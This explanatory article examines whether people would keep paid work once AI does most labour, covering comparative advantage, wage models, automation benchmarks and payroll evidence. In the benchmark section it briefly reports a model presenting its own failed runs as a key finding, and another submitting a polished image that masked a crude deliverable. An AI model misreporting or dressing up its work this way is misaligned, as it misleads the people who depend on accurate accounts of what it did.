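# Whether humans would keep jobs once AI systems do most of the work, and what could protect them

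## What it means for humans to keep their jobs

Labour economists and AI policy researchers study whether people would still have paid work once artificial intelligence does most of the work in an economy. The question usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every economically valuable task, including physical ones, given enough computing power. People have feared for their jobs since spinning and weaving were mechanised, but so far new kinds of work have appeared as old ones vanished. Unlike a power loom, AGI could do the new kinds of work too.

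Some economists expect AI systems to do so much additional work that the human share of the total shrinks, even though as many people as before have jobs. Critics answer that AI systems might make more productive use of the land, energy and food that people need, so wages could fall below the cost of staying alive. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what "keeping jobs" means. The phrase can refer to several quantities, and a forecast that is right about one may be wrong about another.

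### Five quantities

An imaginary island has 100 working-age adults, all of whom have jobs. Machines do as much work as the people do, so the human share of work, the fraction of all work that people do, is 50%. Each person earns $30,000 a year in wages, for a total of $3 million. The island's total income is $5 million, and the other $2 million goes to the owners of land and machines as rent and dividends. The labour share, the fraction of total income paid to people for working, is therefore 60%. The islanders own all the land and machines, so their income from all sources is the full $5 million.

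Now AI systems arrive. The total amount of work rises fivefold and the island's total income rises to $12 million. That much is compatible with very different outcomes for the islanders:

| | People employed | Human share of work | Wage | Labour share | Islanders' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50% | $30,000 | 60% | $5 million |
| Wages hold | 100 | 10% | $30,000 | 25% | $12 million |
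| Wages rise | 100 | 10% | $72,000 | 60% | $12 million |
| Half the jobs go | 50 | 5% | $30,000 | 12.5% | $12 million |
| Wages collapse | 100 | 10% | $6,000 | 5% | $12 million |
| Wages collapse, outsiders own everything | 100 | 10% | $6,000 | 5% | $0.6 million |

If wages hold, the human share of work drops from a half to a tenth without anyone losing a job or any pay. This is dilution, in which the human share falls because the total amount of work grows while the amount of human work stays the same. The labour share falls too, because the same wages are part of a larger income. It would not fall if the remaining human work became valuable enough to pay $72,000, since people would then do a tenth of the work and still receive 60% of the income.

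Average wages and employment figures can both mislead. When half the jobs go, the average wage does not change, because it covers only people who still have work. When wages collapse, the unemployment rate is zero, but no one can live on their wages if food and shelter cost $10,000 a year. The islanders are still richer than ever as a group, with an average income of $120,000, of which $114,000 comes from property. If outsiders owned that property instead, the first four columns would not change, but the islanders' income would be 95% lower.

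Total income also doesn't show who receives it. An islander who owns no land or machines gets $6,000 in both of the last two cases. To keep a job in any useful sense, such a person needs both an employer willing to hire them and a wage that covers the cost of living.

### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The best-known reason to expect that people would always find something useful to do comes from the British economist David Ricardo, who published it in 1817. His example has two countries and two goods, and hours of work are the only input.

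| Hours needed for one unit | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal needs fewer hours than England to make either good, which economists call an absolute advantage, but the two countries can still save labor by specializing and trading. Without trade, England works 220 hours to make one unit of each good and Portugal works 170, for a total of 390. If England instead makes two units of cloth in 200 hours and Portugal makes two units of wine in 160, they produce the same total output in 360 hours, which saves 30.

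The saving comes from a difference in opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. In the 100 hours England needs to make a unit of cloth, it could make five-sixths of a unit of wine. In the 90 hours Portugal needs, it could make one and one-eighth units of wine. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it gives up less wine to make each unit, even though Portugal makes cloth faster. Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine.

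The same reasoning applies within a workshop. The economics site Econlib gives the example of a master weaver in Lancashire around 1800 who was faster than the apprentice at everything but still had the apprentice wind the bobbins, because winding took time away from the loom. The example works only if the master's lead differs between tasks. Suppose the master weaves four times as fast as the apprentice but winds only twice as fast. Then the pair loses twice as much cloth for each bobbin the master winds as for each one the apprentice winds. If the master were twice as fast at both tasks, the loss would be the same whoever wound the bobbin, and they would gain nothing by specialising.

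Econlib then puts AI in the master's place. An AI system is limited by compute, the computing power it runs on, much as a person is limited by time. An algorithm may read chest X-rays better than a radiologist, but the compute needed to handle one patient's whole case could be used to read thousands of other scans, so the radiologist still talks with the patient. How much this protects jobs depends on how scarce compute remains.

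Ricardo's theorem proves that two parties with different opportunity costs can produce more by specialising, and that at some prices both end up better off than they would be alone. In the example, both gain if a unit of cloth trades for anything between five-sixths of a unit and one and an eighth units of wine. Almost all of the gain goes to Portugal near the bottom of that range and to England near the top. The theorem does not determine where in the range the price will fall.

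A country can also gain from trade and still not have enough to live on. Suppose that England has only 150 hours of work available and that its people need one unit of each good to survive. On its own, England can make about 0.68 units of each. By specialising in cloth and trading one for one, it gets 0.75 units of each, which is a gain, as Ricardo showed, but still less than its people need.

If Portugal became a hundred times faster at making both goods, it would need 0.9 hours for cloth and 0.8 for wine. Its opportunity costs would not change, so neither would the pattern of trade or the range of possible prices. At one-for-one trade, an hour of English work would earn 0.8% of what an hour of Portuguese work earned, down from 80%, but the English worker would still get as much cloth and wine as before. England could not do much worse than this, because it could refuse to trade and make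 its own wine at 120 hours a unit, provided it still had its own vineyards and pastures. Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency, so his argument is weaker for people who have no land to support themselves on.

### What sets a wage

Economists explain wages by marginal product, which is the extra output from adding one more unit of an input while everything else stays fixed. Suppose three bakers sharing one oven make 240 loaves a day and four make 260, so the fourth adds 20. The owner will not pay a fourth baker more than the value of 20 loaves, and if the owner offers much less, a rival bakery can profitably offer more. Because the four bakers are interchangeable, the other three cannot get higher wages either. All four earn about the value of 20 loaves a day, even though they make an average of 65 each.

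New equipment can move this figure in either direction. With a second oven, the fourth baker might add 70 loaves, and wages in the trade would rise. A machine that does everything a baker does for the price of five loaves a day would lower wages, because no owner would pay a baker more than that. The effect of AI on wages therefore depends largely on whether it works alongside people or replaces them, and one system may do both in different trades.

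In this account, a baker's wage depends on how much their work adds to output, and it can fall below what they need to live. The subsistence wage is the lowest wage that buys the food, shelter and energy a person needs, so it depends on the price of those things. If a baker needs ten loaves' worth a day and the market offers five, the baker cannot live on the wage even though the market is working as the theory describes. Horses are the usual comparison, because after the car arrived they could still pull a cart but few could earn their feed. A legal minimum wage of ten loaves would not close the gap by itself, because the owner would buy the machine and the baker would be unemployed instead of poorly paid. A forecast about the number of jobs therefore means little without a forecast about wages.

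### The lump of labour fallacy

Critics often reply that predictions of mass unemployment rely on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. When a machine does the work of half the bakers, it also makes bread cheaper or the bakery's owner richer, and somebody spends the difference on furniture, haircuts or better bread. That spending pays for work that nobody was doing before. Someone who believes the amount of work is fixed overlooks this and concludes that nothing will replace the lost bakers' jobs. The idea that a country can create jobs by making everyone work fewer hours is based on the same belief.

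The reply correctly holds that the total amount of work can grow, but it doesn't establish who will do the additional work. In the past, people did much of it because machines were specialized. A machine that bakes bread cannot cut hair, for example, but an AGI could do both. Even if there is no limit to the work worth doing, AI systems could take the new work along with the old if they can do it for less than a person needs to live on. However, AI systems won't necessarily do every task they can do, since the compute may be more valuable for other tasks.

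### How close AI is to doing most of the work

All of this matters in practice only if AI comes close to doing every task. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning are a poor guide to how close it is, and two recent tests use paid work instead.

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on real freelance commissions, such as product models, animated advertisements and floor plans. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects span 23 fields and in total took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. That averages roughly 25 hours and $580 a project. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

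When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded model, Fable 5.2, in November. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz singled out a large gain on the index among the model's benchmark results, and took it as proof that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

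For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, about a quarter of the average professional's fee. Most attempts failed, so if every attempt had used the full allowance, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, not including the cost of paying people to identify the acceptable ones. That checking is hard to automate. An AI judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

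The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates on this index did not fall as the time a professional needed went up, so these results don't suggest that AI will take over short jobs before long ones. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

The index uses self-contained projects, unlike most of an employee's work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% in the October 2026 round. One of them, GPT-6 Astra,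 ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

That result slightly understates what AI can do at Epoch, because the group had already dropped one task, making basic charts, after a model learned to do it acceptably on the first try most of the time. Both tests also leave out physical work, which the definition of AGI includes. Models are improving at that too. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has controlled robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube.

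AI had barely affected employment by the middle of 2026. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of heavy losses in white-collar work. Hong and colleagues suggest that the effect may lag partly because employers still need a person to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets two-thirds of the standard. They expect much larger economic effects as more tasks pass the full standard, as chart-making did at Epoch.

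## A smaller share of a larger amount of work

Employment figures could stay flat even if AI came to do most of the work in an economy. Lydia Nottingham makes this argument in a blog post from early 2026. She was answering economists who say they will believe in transformative AI once it shows up in the statistics on GDP or employment. Nottingham expects AI to raise GDP, but she sees no reason why employment must fall with it. Her argument has three premises:

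1. The total amount of work in an economy can grow.
2. As companies deploy AI, the total does grow, and AI systems do most of the added work.
3. The human share of work is a ratio, so it falls whenever the total grows faster than human work does.

A falling human share of work therefore does not imply fewer human jobs. Nottingham claims only that we cannot tell from the falling share alone whether employment will decline, or by how much.

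Historical evidence supports the first premise, and the third is arithmetic, but the second is a forecast. If a shortage of energy or materials kept the total amount of work from growing, any work that AI systems did would replace work that people do now.

### Four billion people among a trillion workers

Nottingham supports the first premise with a rough estimate of how much work machines already do. She measures work in worker-equivalents, each the amount of work an average worker in 1700 could do in a year. She puts today's economy at about 4 billion human workers and 100 billion worker-equivalents of non-human work, so people do about 4% of the total. She estimates that between 1900 and 2020, human work grew about 2.5 times and total work about 16 times. These figures imply that people did roughly a quarter of all work in 1900 and only about 2.5% of the work added since.

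The 4% depends heavily on which tasks are compared. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, and a smartphone can do about 500 billion such multiplications in that time. On that task, one phone does five times as much work as all the machines in Nottingham's estimate. She acknowledges that the number would change with a different base year, but her argument doesn't depend on an exact figure.

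A small share of the work can also earn a large share of the income. AI Frontiers puts labour's share of US national income at about two-thirds, while business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4% of GDP. That investment is small even though computers do an enormous number of operations, because each operation costs almost nothing.

Nottingham then imagines an economy with the equivalent of a trillion workers, of whom 0.04% are people in management and oversight, "with no hit to human employment". The percentage is wrong by a factor of ten:

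| | Total work, in worker-equivalents | Human share | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, on Nottingham's estimate | 104 billion | 4% | 4 billion |
| A trillion workers, all jobs kept | 1 trillion | 0.4% | 4 billion |
| A trillion workers, Nottingham's percentage | 1 trillion | 0.04% | 400 million |
| Nottingham's percentage, all jobs kept | 10 trillion | 0.04% | 4 billion |

At 0.04% of a trillion, only 400 million people would have jobs, a loss of 90%. The argument still holds despite this error, because 4 billion people could keep their jobs in an economy that large. They would make up 0.4% of the total, so "less than 1% human" could describe either full employment or the loss of nine jobs in ten.

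### From a possibility to a forecast

To predict that employment will hold up, Nottingham would also need to assume either that AI systems add work without taking over what people already do, or that the people they displace find other paid work.

The human share of work falls both when AI does additional work and when it replaces people, so the share alone doesn't show whether anyone has lost a job. A legal advice service might use AI to answer thousands of small questions that nobody would have paid a lawyer to answer, which adds work without taking anyone's job. If a law firm uses the same AI in place of its paralegals, they lose their jobs and need openings elsewhere. Growth in total work does not guarantee those openings, because AI systems could do the new work too.

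Nottingham offers one reason to expect such openings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Nottingham argues that if such a country appeared tomorrow, investors might move money towards it, but it would need some inputs that people could supply and it could not. This is plausible for AI that only thinks, because people would have to build the data centre, connect the power and carry out the experiments. AGI in the sense used here can also do physical work, so it could supply many of those inputs itself.

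### A fixed list of tasks

Nottingham contrasts her view with a well-known economic model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The model divides all human work into tasks of differing complexity, and machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. Nottingham objects that the model assumes a fixed number of tasks, all of which people do at the start.

The model fixes the list of task types, but the economy can do more of each. In the scenario where machines can do every task within 20 years, output afterwards grows by 18% a year. The formula Nottingham quotes gives the fraction of task types below a given complexity, so it reaches 100% at the top of the scale however much work the economy does. People don't start out doing everything either. Korinek and Suh begin their simulations with machines able to do 61% of the task types. They chose that figure and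 the initial stock of machinery so that labour would start with 66% of income.

They keep the list fixed because they break work down into very small pieces, such as recalling a theory or recognising the expression on a student's face. New jobs then combine old pieces in new ways. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It involves deciding what result is wanted, drafting a request, reading the answer, judging it and deciding whether to try again. People did all these things long before prompt engineering was a job. If machines could do every piece, they could also do jobs that nobody has invented yet, except where customers want a human or the law requires one.

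Wages in the model adjust until employers want to hire everyone, so pay can collapse while everyone has a job, as on the imaginary island. Machines and people in the model are equally productive at any task both can do. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements, which means that extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. As machines become able to do more tasks, wages at first rise steeply. They peak when machines can do about 83% of task types and have fallen by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%.

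The reason is that workers crowd into fewer tasks as machines take over the rest. When machines can do 80% of the tasks, the ten units of machinery are spread over that 80% and the single unit of labour over the remaining 20%. Each machine task gets 12.5 units of effort and each human task only 5, so human effort is scarce and employers pay well for it. When machines can do 91%, the same workers are spread over less than half as many tasks as before. Every task then gets 11 units, and another worker is worth no more to an employer than another machine.

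Neither labour nor machinery grows in this example, so people do one-eleventh of the work throughout. Everyone is employed, but wages still fall by 85%. In the scenarios that reach AGI, the stock of machinery keeps growing, so people do a shrinking share of a growing amount of work and all remain employed. This is the outcome Nottingham describes, but with collapsed wages.

### Machines that need no operator

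Nottingham's historical figures may also be a poor guide to AI. Most of the machines she counts extended what a person could do. A farmer guided the plough, and a clerk decided what to enter in the spreadsheet, so more machines meant more work for the people directing them. Some readers of her post objected that AI replaces the human thinking that directs the machines. If so, the fact that machine work and employment rose together for a century is weak evidence that they will keep rising together.

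Nottingham's post suggests that people would still maintain AI systems in ways the systems could not, help direct them, check decisions the systems were unsure of, monitor their internal activity, and answer for what AI agents did on their behalf. An earlier wording also suggested that the law might require human oversight, giving the example of the people who sat in Tesla's robotaxis and watched the road without touching the controls. She thought people might stay involved even where safety did not require it, to set priorities or to smooth the economic transition.

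One reader replied that Waymo's taxis no longer carry safety drivers and that Amazon's Zoox vehicles don't have a steering wheel. The safety driver's job was a stage in developing the product, and companies had a strong incentive to end it. Another reader agreed that people would oversee important AI work for some time but doubted that this would provide enough jobs for everyone.

The second doubt is harder to answer. If 4 billion people oversaw an economy of 10 trillion worker-equivalents, each would oversee about 2,500. If better tools let one person oversee 25,000, then 400 million people would be enough, and employers would have little reason to hire the other 3.6 billion as overseers. Many people might also be unable to supervise systems more capable than they are. Oversight can therefore explain why some human jobs would survive, but it would support full employment only if the need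 for overseers grew as fast as AI work did.

In a note added later, Nottingham says that after reading about the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction of a 15-hour working week, she now thinks it both likely and desirable that people will work fewer hours, which she counts as falling employment. She suggests that one good outcome might be a universal basic income that requires each person to do one to five hours of economically productive work a year.

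Under such a scheme, a headcount would count everyone as employed. But 4 billion people working five hours a year would supply 20 billion hours, about as much as 10 million people working full time. They would live on the basic income and have to work to receive it. Nottingham still maintains that AI doing more work does not by itself mean people must do less, but she no longer treats stable employment as the outcome to hope for.

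### What became of farm workers

Farming is the best historical case of displaced people finding other work. AI Frontiers reports that 80% to 90% of American workers worked in agriculture in the 18th century and that fewer than 2% do today. Real income per worker in the United States is now about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century, although farm labourers of that time might reasonably have expected to become destitute if they had been told about the combine harvester.

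Workers left farming even as it grew. They found other work because machines had made farming very productive while leaving much of the rest of the economy to people. Corn now sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and retailing, which all still use a lot of labour.

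AI Frontiers concludes that workers should hope AI will be far better than they are at whatever it takes over. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person still takes the job but barely lowers prices, so other workers have little extra money to spend on new services. If the machine is thousands of times cheaper, the same job is lost, but everyone else becomes noticeably richer.

The move out of farming also took generations, and some people suffered badly during it. Threshing machines spread quickly in England before 1830 and took away an important source of winter work. Labourers responded with the Captain Swing riots, breaking machines and burning buildings. Areas where other work was easier to find had few or no riots. Many of the rioters had no land to fall back on, because landowners had been enclosing the commons for decades.

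Farm workers could move to other jobs because those jobs needed people. AI Frontiers accepts that if machines surpassed humans at every task, this would no longer be true and workers' share of income would become vanishingly small. It considers such a future far off, partly because places like hospitals involve so much physical work. The farming example is therefore good evidence that an economy can lose most of its existing jobs without lasting unemployment, but only if machines cannot also do the new jobs.

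### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers can use payroll records to look for both displacement and recovery as they happen. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use data from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks, and compare employment in those groups for workers of different ages.

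The first version of the study, in August 2025, became known for a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. That figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. The August 2026 revision emphasizes a simpler comparison. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. The 13% and 19% figures are not directly comparable, but by the newer measure the gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.

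Experienced workers show no similar gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Among young workers, growth in less exposed occupations made up for about two-thirds of the jobs lost in exposed ones, so total employment for this group fell by 1.9%. At these firms, growth in other jobs has offset most of the displacement so far, though those jobs did not necessarily go to the same people.

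The gap comes from slower hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Employers can reduce the amount of human work without dismissing anyone, and the people affected are those who never got a first job in the field.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also classified occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly carries out tasks, but employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in those where AI mostly assists a person.

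### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. Differences in education make it hardest to interpret. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs shrinks the difference to 9 points. A rival explanation is that the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment would remove part of AI's real effect.

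The timing is also open to dispute. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned them to their earlier level, but the other 17 or so took them below it. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and might have slowed hiring. But adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

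Remote work is another possible explanation, since it may make employers less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as they could using payroll data and found that the link remained.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a drop that could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with a gap of more than 20 points in both. They differ most on education, health and public administration, partly because the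 Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

The evidence that hiring of young people into exposed office jobs has slowed is thus fairly strong. There is much less basis for saying how much of the slowdown AI caused, or for applying the 19% to the whole country.

### The US labour market in late 2026

National figures show a weak but not collapsing labour market. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, compared with 4.4% in December 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

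The fall in unemployment doesn't show that more people found work, because people who stop looking no longer count as unemployed. The US labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. The share of adults in work is a better measure, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives it as 59.3%. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier.

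Economists disagree about what this means. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong", saying that almost everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described an economy with little hiring and little firing. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas sees a new normal of slow job growth, in which more of the growth in output comes from productivity. None of them blames AI for the lost jobs, and investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

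Husby's description resembles dilution, since output grows while the number of workers hardly changes. But productivity can rise for many reasons, and a shrinking labour force would slow job growth even without AI. The monthly totals don't show which of these causes is responsible.

### What present data can show about full automation

Data like these can test Nottingham's missing premise for today's AI systems by showing which jobs employers have stopped filling, whether other work makes up the difference, and how quickly. So far, the payroll study suggests some displacement among young workers and a large but incomplete recovery elsewhere.

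Projecting such trends to AGI is much riskier. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* lists as its first mistake the assumption that employment falls roughly in proportion to automation. Unemployment in the United States is below 5% after many waves of new technology, so extensive automation evidently need not eliminate many jobs. The essay treats this mainly as grounds for optimism. But if the relationship isn't linear, employment could also hold steady through a lot of automation and then drop sharply. In Korinek and Suh's example, the economy still has full employment and rising wages when machines can do 80% of tasks, and the 85% fall in pay comes later. In their fastest scenario, machines master every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three.

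A sudden fall in wages would not prove full automation was close, either. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many difficult tasks to people. Wages collapse at first but recover from about the ninth year, because by then the economy has built so much machinery that labor is scarce relative to it again.

In a summary of their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they do not know whether the trends will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. They add that their measures of AI use mostly cover existing tasks and only partly capture new kinds of work. This gap matters because past recoveries depended on people getting the new jobs. If companies began giving new kinds of work to AI systems from the start, it would be an early sign that this source of employment was disappearing, even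 while unemployment remained at 4%.

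## Comparative advantage when computing power is limited

Even if AI systems could do every job, old or new, there might not be enough of them to do all the work. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this argument in March 2024 in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024). He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything, but thinks it possible, and perhaps even likely, that most people would still have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to those of 2024.

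Many readers took this as a promise that good jobs would last whatever happened. Smith reposted the essay with clarifications (on 28 March 2026, according to Personal Learnings' *Noahpinion*, an index of his posts). There he stresses that he was describing a possibility that depends on something limiting the amount of AI without also limiting people. He suggests two such limits: a shortage of compute, and restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. Of these, only the shortage of compute could protect jobs without a political decision.

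### A limit that applies only to AI

Smith calls this kind of limit a producer-specific constraint, meaning that one producer's output is limited by something its rivals don't need. His example, which he traces to economics textbooks, is similar to that of the master weaver and the apprentice. A venture capitalist called Marc hires a secretary who types more slowly than he does. The constraint is Marc's time, and the secretary's work doesn't use any of it. If Marc could copy himself for less than a secretary's salary, he would have no reason to hire the secretary.

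Companies can copy an AI system, but every running copy needs compute, and the world has a finite amount of it at any moment. Human brains and muscles don't use any. Smith therefore expects the owners of compute to reserve it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Compute limits only AI, but people need energy too, and Smith concedes that his argument could fail if AI and people competed for it.

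### The doctor and the engineer

Smith gives an example with invented numbers. One gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in a one-hour appointment.

The AI is five times as good a doctor as the human, but using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If they swap, the AI produces $1,000 and the human, who is presumably much worse at engineering than at medicine, adds less than $200. The human doctor therefore keeps the job.

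The example shows who should do the work but not what the doctor will earn. Patients won't pay more than $200, since that is what the appointment is worth to them. They also won't pay more than the same care would cost from an AI. A human hour provides a fifth as much doctoring as a unit of compute, so the fee cannot exceed a fifth of the price of that unit:

| Price of a unit of compute | A fifth of that price | Most a human doctor can charge per hour |
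|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

When compute costs $2,000 a unit, the $400 ceiling on the doctor's fee has no effect because the appointment is worth only $200. Below $1,000 a unit, the price of compute determines the most a doctor can charge. A doctor who needs $10 an hour to live on can survive on the fee only while compute costs at least $50 a unit. The AI is equally good at medicine in the top and bottom rows, so the doctor is protected entirely by the high price of compute.

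The economist Josh Hendrickson states the comparison in general terms in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026). Let *w* be the hourly wage and *c* the price of a unit of compute. For a given task, let *L* be what a person produces in an hour and *A* what AI produces with a unit of compute. Employers use people whenever the labor cost per unit of output, *w/L*, is less than the compute cost, *c/A*. If *L* is $200 and *A* is $1,000, as in Smith's example, *w* must be less than *c*/5, the same ceiling as in the table.

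Hendrickson expects people to keep some tasks however good AI becomes, because wages would fall relative to the price of compute until hiring people was worthwhile again. Cheaper labour would also encourage businesses to invent new tasks for people. But he grants that wages might have to fall to subsistence level first, which would make comparative advantage little comfort. *Why I'm worried about job loss* also argues that comparative advantage can hold while wages collapse and most income goes to the owners of capital.

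Smith comes close to this position in a postscript about the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. He concludes that people would never become useless but would lose the large premium their skills now earn. This supports the claim that jobs would be plentiful much better than the claim that they would be high-paying.

### Whether wealth keeps compute expensive

Several readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that they were confusing the cost of producing compute with its opportunity cost. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and that when people spend this new wealth, AI's best uses become more valuable. Diverting AI to lesser tasks then means giving up more value. Smith concluded that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit and that no amount of abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant.

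He adds that if output per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. They could afford to, but a rich patient has no more reason than a poor one to overpay for the same care. If the AI were still five times as good as the human doctor, the doctor could charge $2,000 only if compute cost at least $10,000 a unit, five times as much as in Smith's example.

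A reader commenting on Noahpinion, Smith's blog, explained why compute might never be that expensive. Suppose an AI costs one cent an hour to run and makes $1,000 an hour trading stocks. Its owners will run more copies, but the billionth copy won't make $1,000 an hour, because stock trading doesn't offer a trillion dollars an hour in profits. Once another trader would make less than the $100 an hour an AI doctor could make, owners start running AI doctors instead. They keep adding doctors until one more would bring in less than a cent an hour, so human doctors could compete only by charging even less.

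The disagreement is about which use of AI sets the price of compute. In a competitive market, the least valuable use that still gets compute sets the price, just as the fourth baker's 20 loaves set the wage for all four. Suppose the first million units of compute could each produce at least $2,000, and the first ten billion could each produce at least $1. If the world has a million units, each rents for about $2,000. If it has ten billion, each rents for about $1, even though some still produce $2,000 or more. If everyone then becomes ten times richer and every use of AI becomes ten times as valuable, the price with ten billion units rises to $10, and the human doctor can charge up to $2.

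Smith is right that wealth pushes the price of compute up, but the reader is also right that abundance pushes it down. The price would keep rising only if demand always grew faster than supply, and Smith gives no reason to expect that.

Some other objections from readers are weaker. One reader compared AI to a music file, which its owner can copy for both a rich customer and a poor one. Copying the AI is free, but each copy still needs compute to run. Another reader argued that people who build a medical AI care about medicine and would never consider using it to trade stocks. Even so, if traders will pay $2,000 for a unit of compute, a hospital has to pay as much, and may decide that a human doctor is cheaper.

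Smith's main evidence that the supply of compute will stay limited is Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a semiconductor factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen like that, so he infers that compute is hard to produce because of other bottlenecks specific to chipmaking. But if a factory costs twice as much and produces ten times as much computing power, compute becomes cheaper. Computing has become far cheaper over the decades, even as chip factories have become more expensive.

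### Newman's objections

Within days of Smith's original post, the technology blogger Steve Newman replied with *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He accepts the principle for ordinary labour markets but argues that it relies on simplifying assumptions that would fail in a world full of highly capable AI.

Newman begins with the quality of the work. He would not want a human surgeon if AI surgeons had a higher success rate, and he doubts that anyone would have a person drive a delivery van if AI drove more safely. A reader of Newman's post on Second Thoughts replied that human work would be worse but much cheaper, because the AI systems would be used for research worth trillions. That is a good answer for haircuts, where a poor result does little harm, but it is less convincing for surgery. If a human surgeon loses one more patient in every thousand than an AI does, and patients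 would pay $10,000 to avoid that extra risk, they will choose the human only if the AI operation costs at least $10,000 more.

Newman also points out that most jobs use up something valuable besides the worker's time, and that AI could make a better product from the same inputs. Smith's example leaves this out because the doctor uses only time. Suppose an AI tailor can make a $300 suit from some cloth, while a human tailor can make only a $90 suit from the same cloth. Competition between the firms using AI could push the price of the cloth above $90, and then a human tailor could not make a profit even by working for nothing. People would need jobs that use few materials, such as tutoring or keeping someone company.

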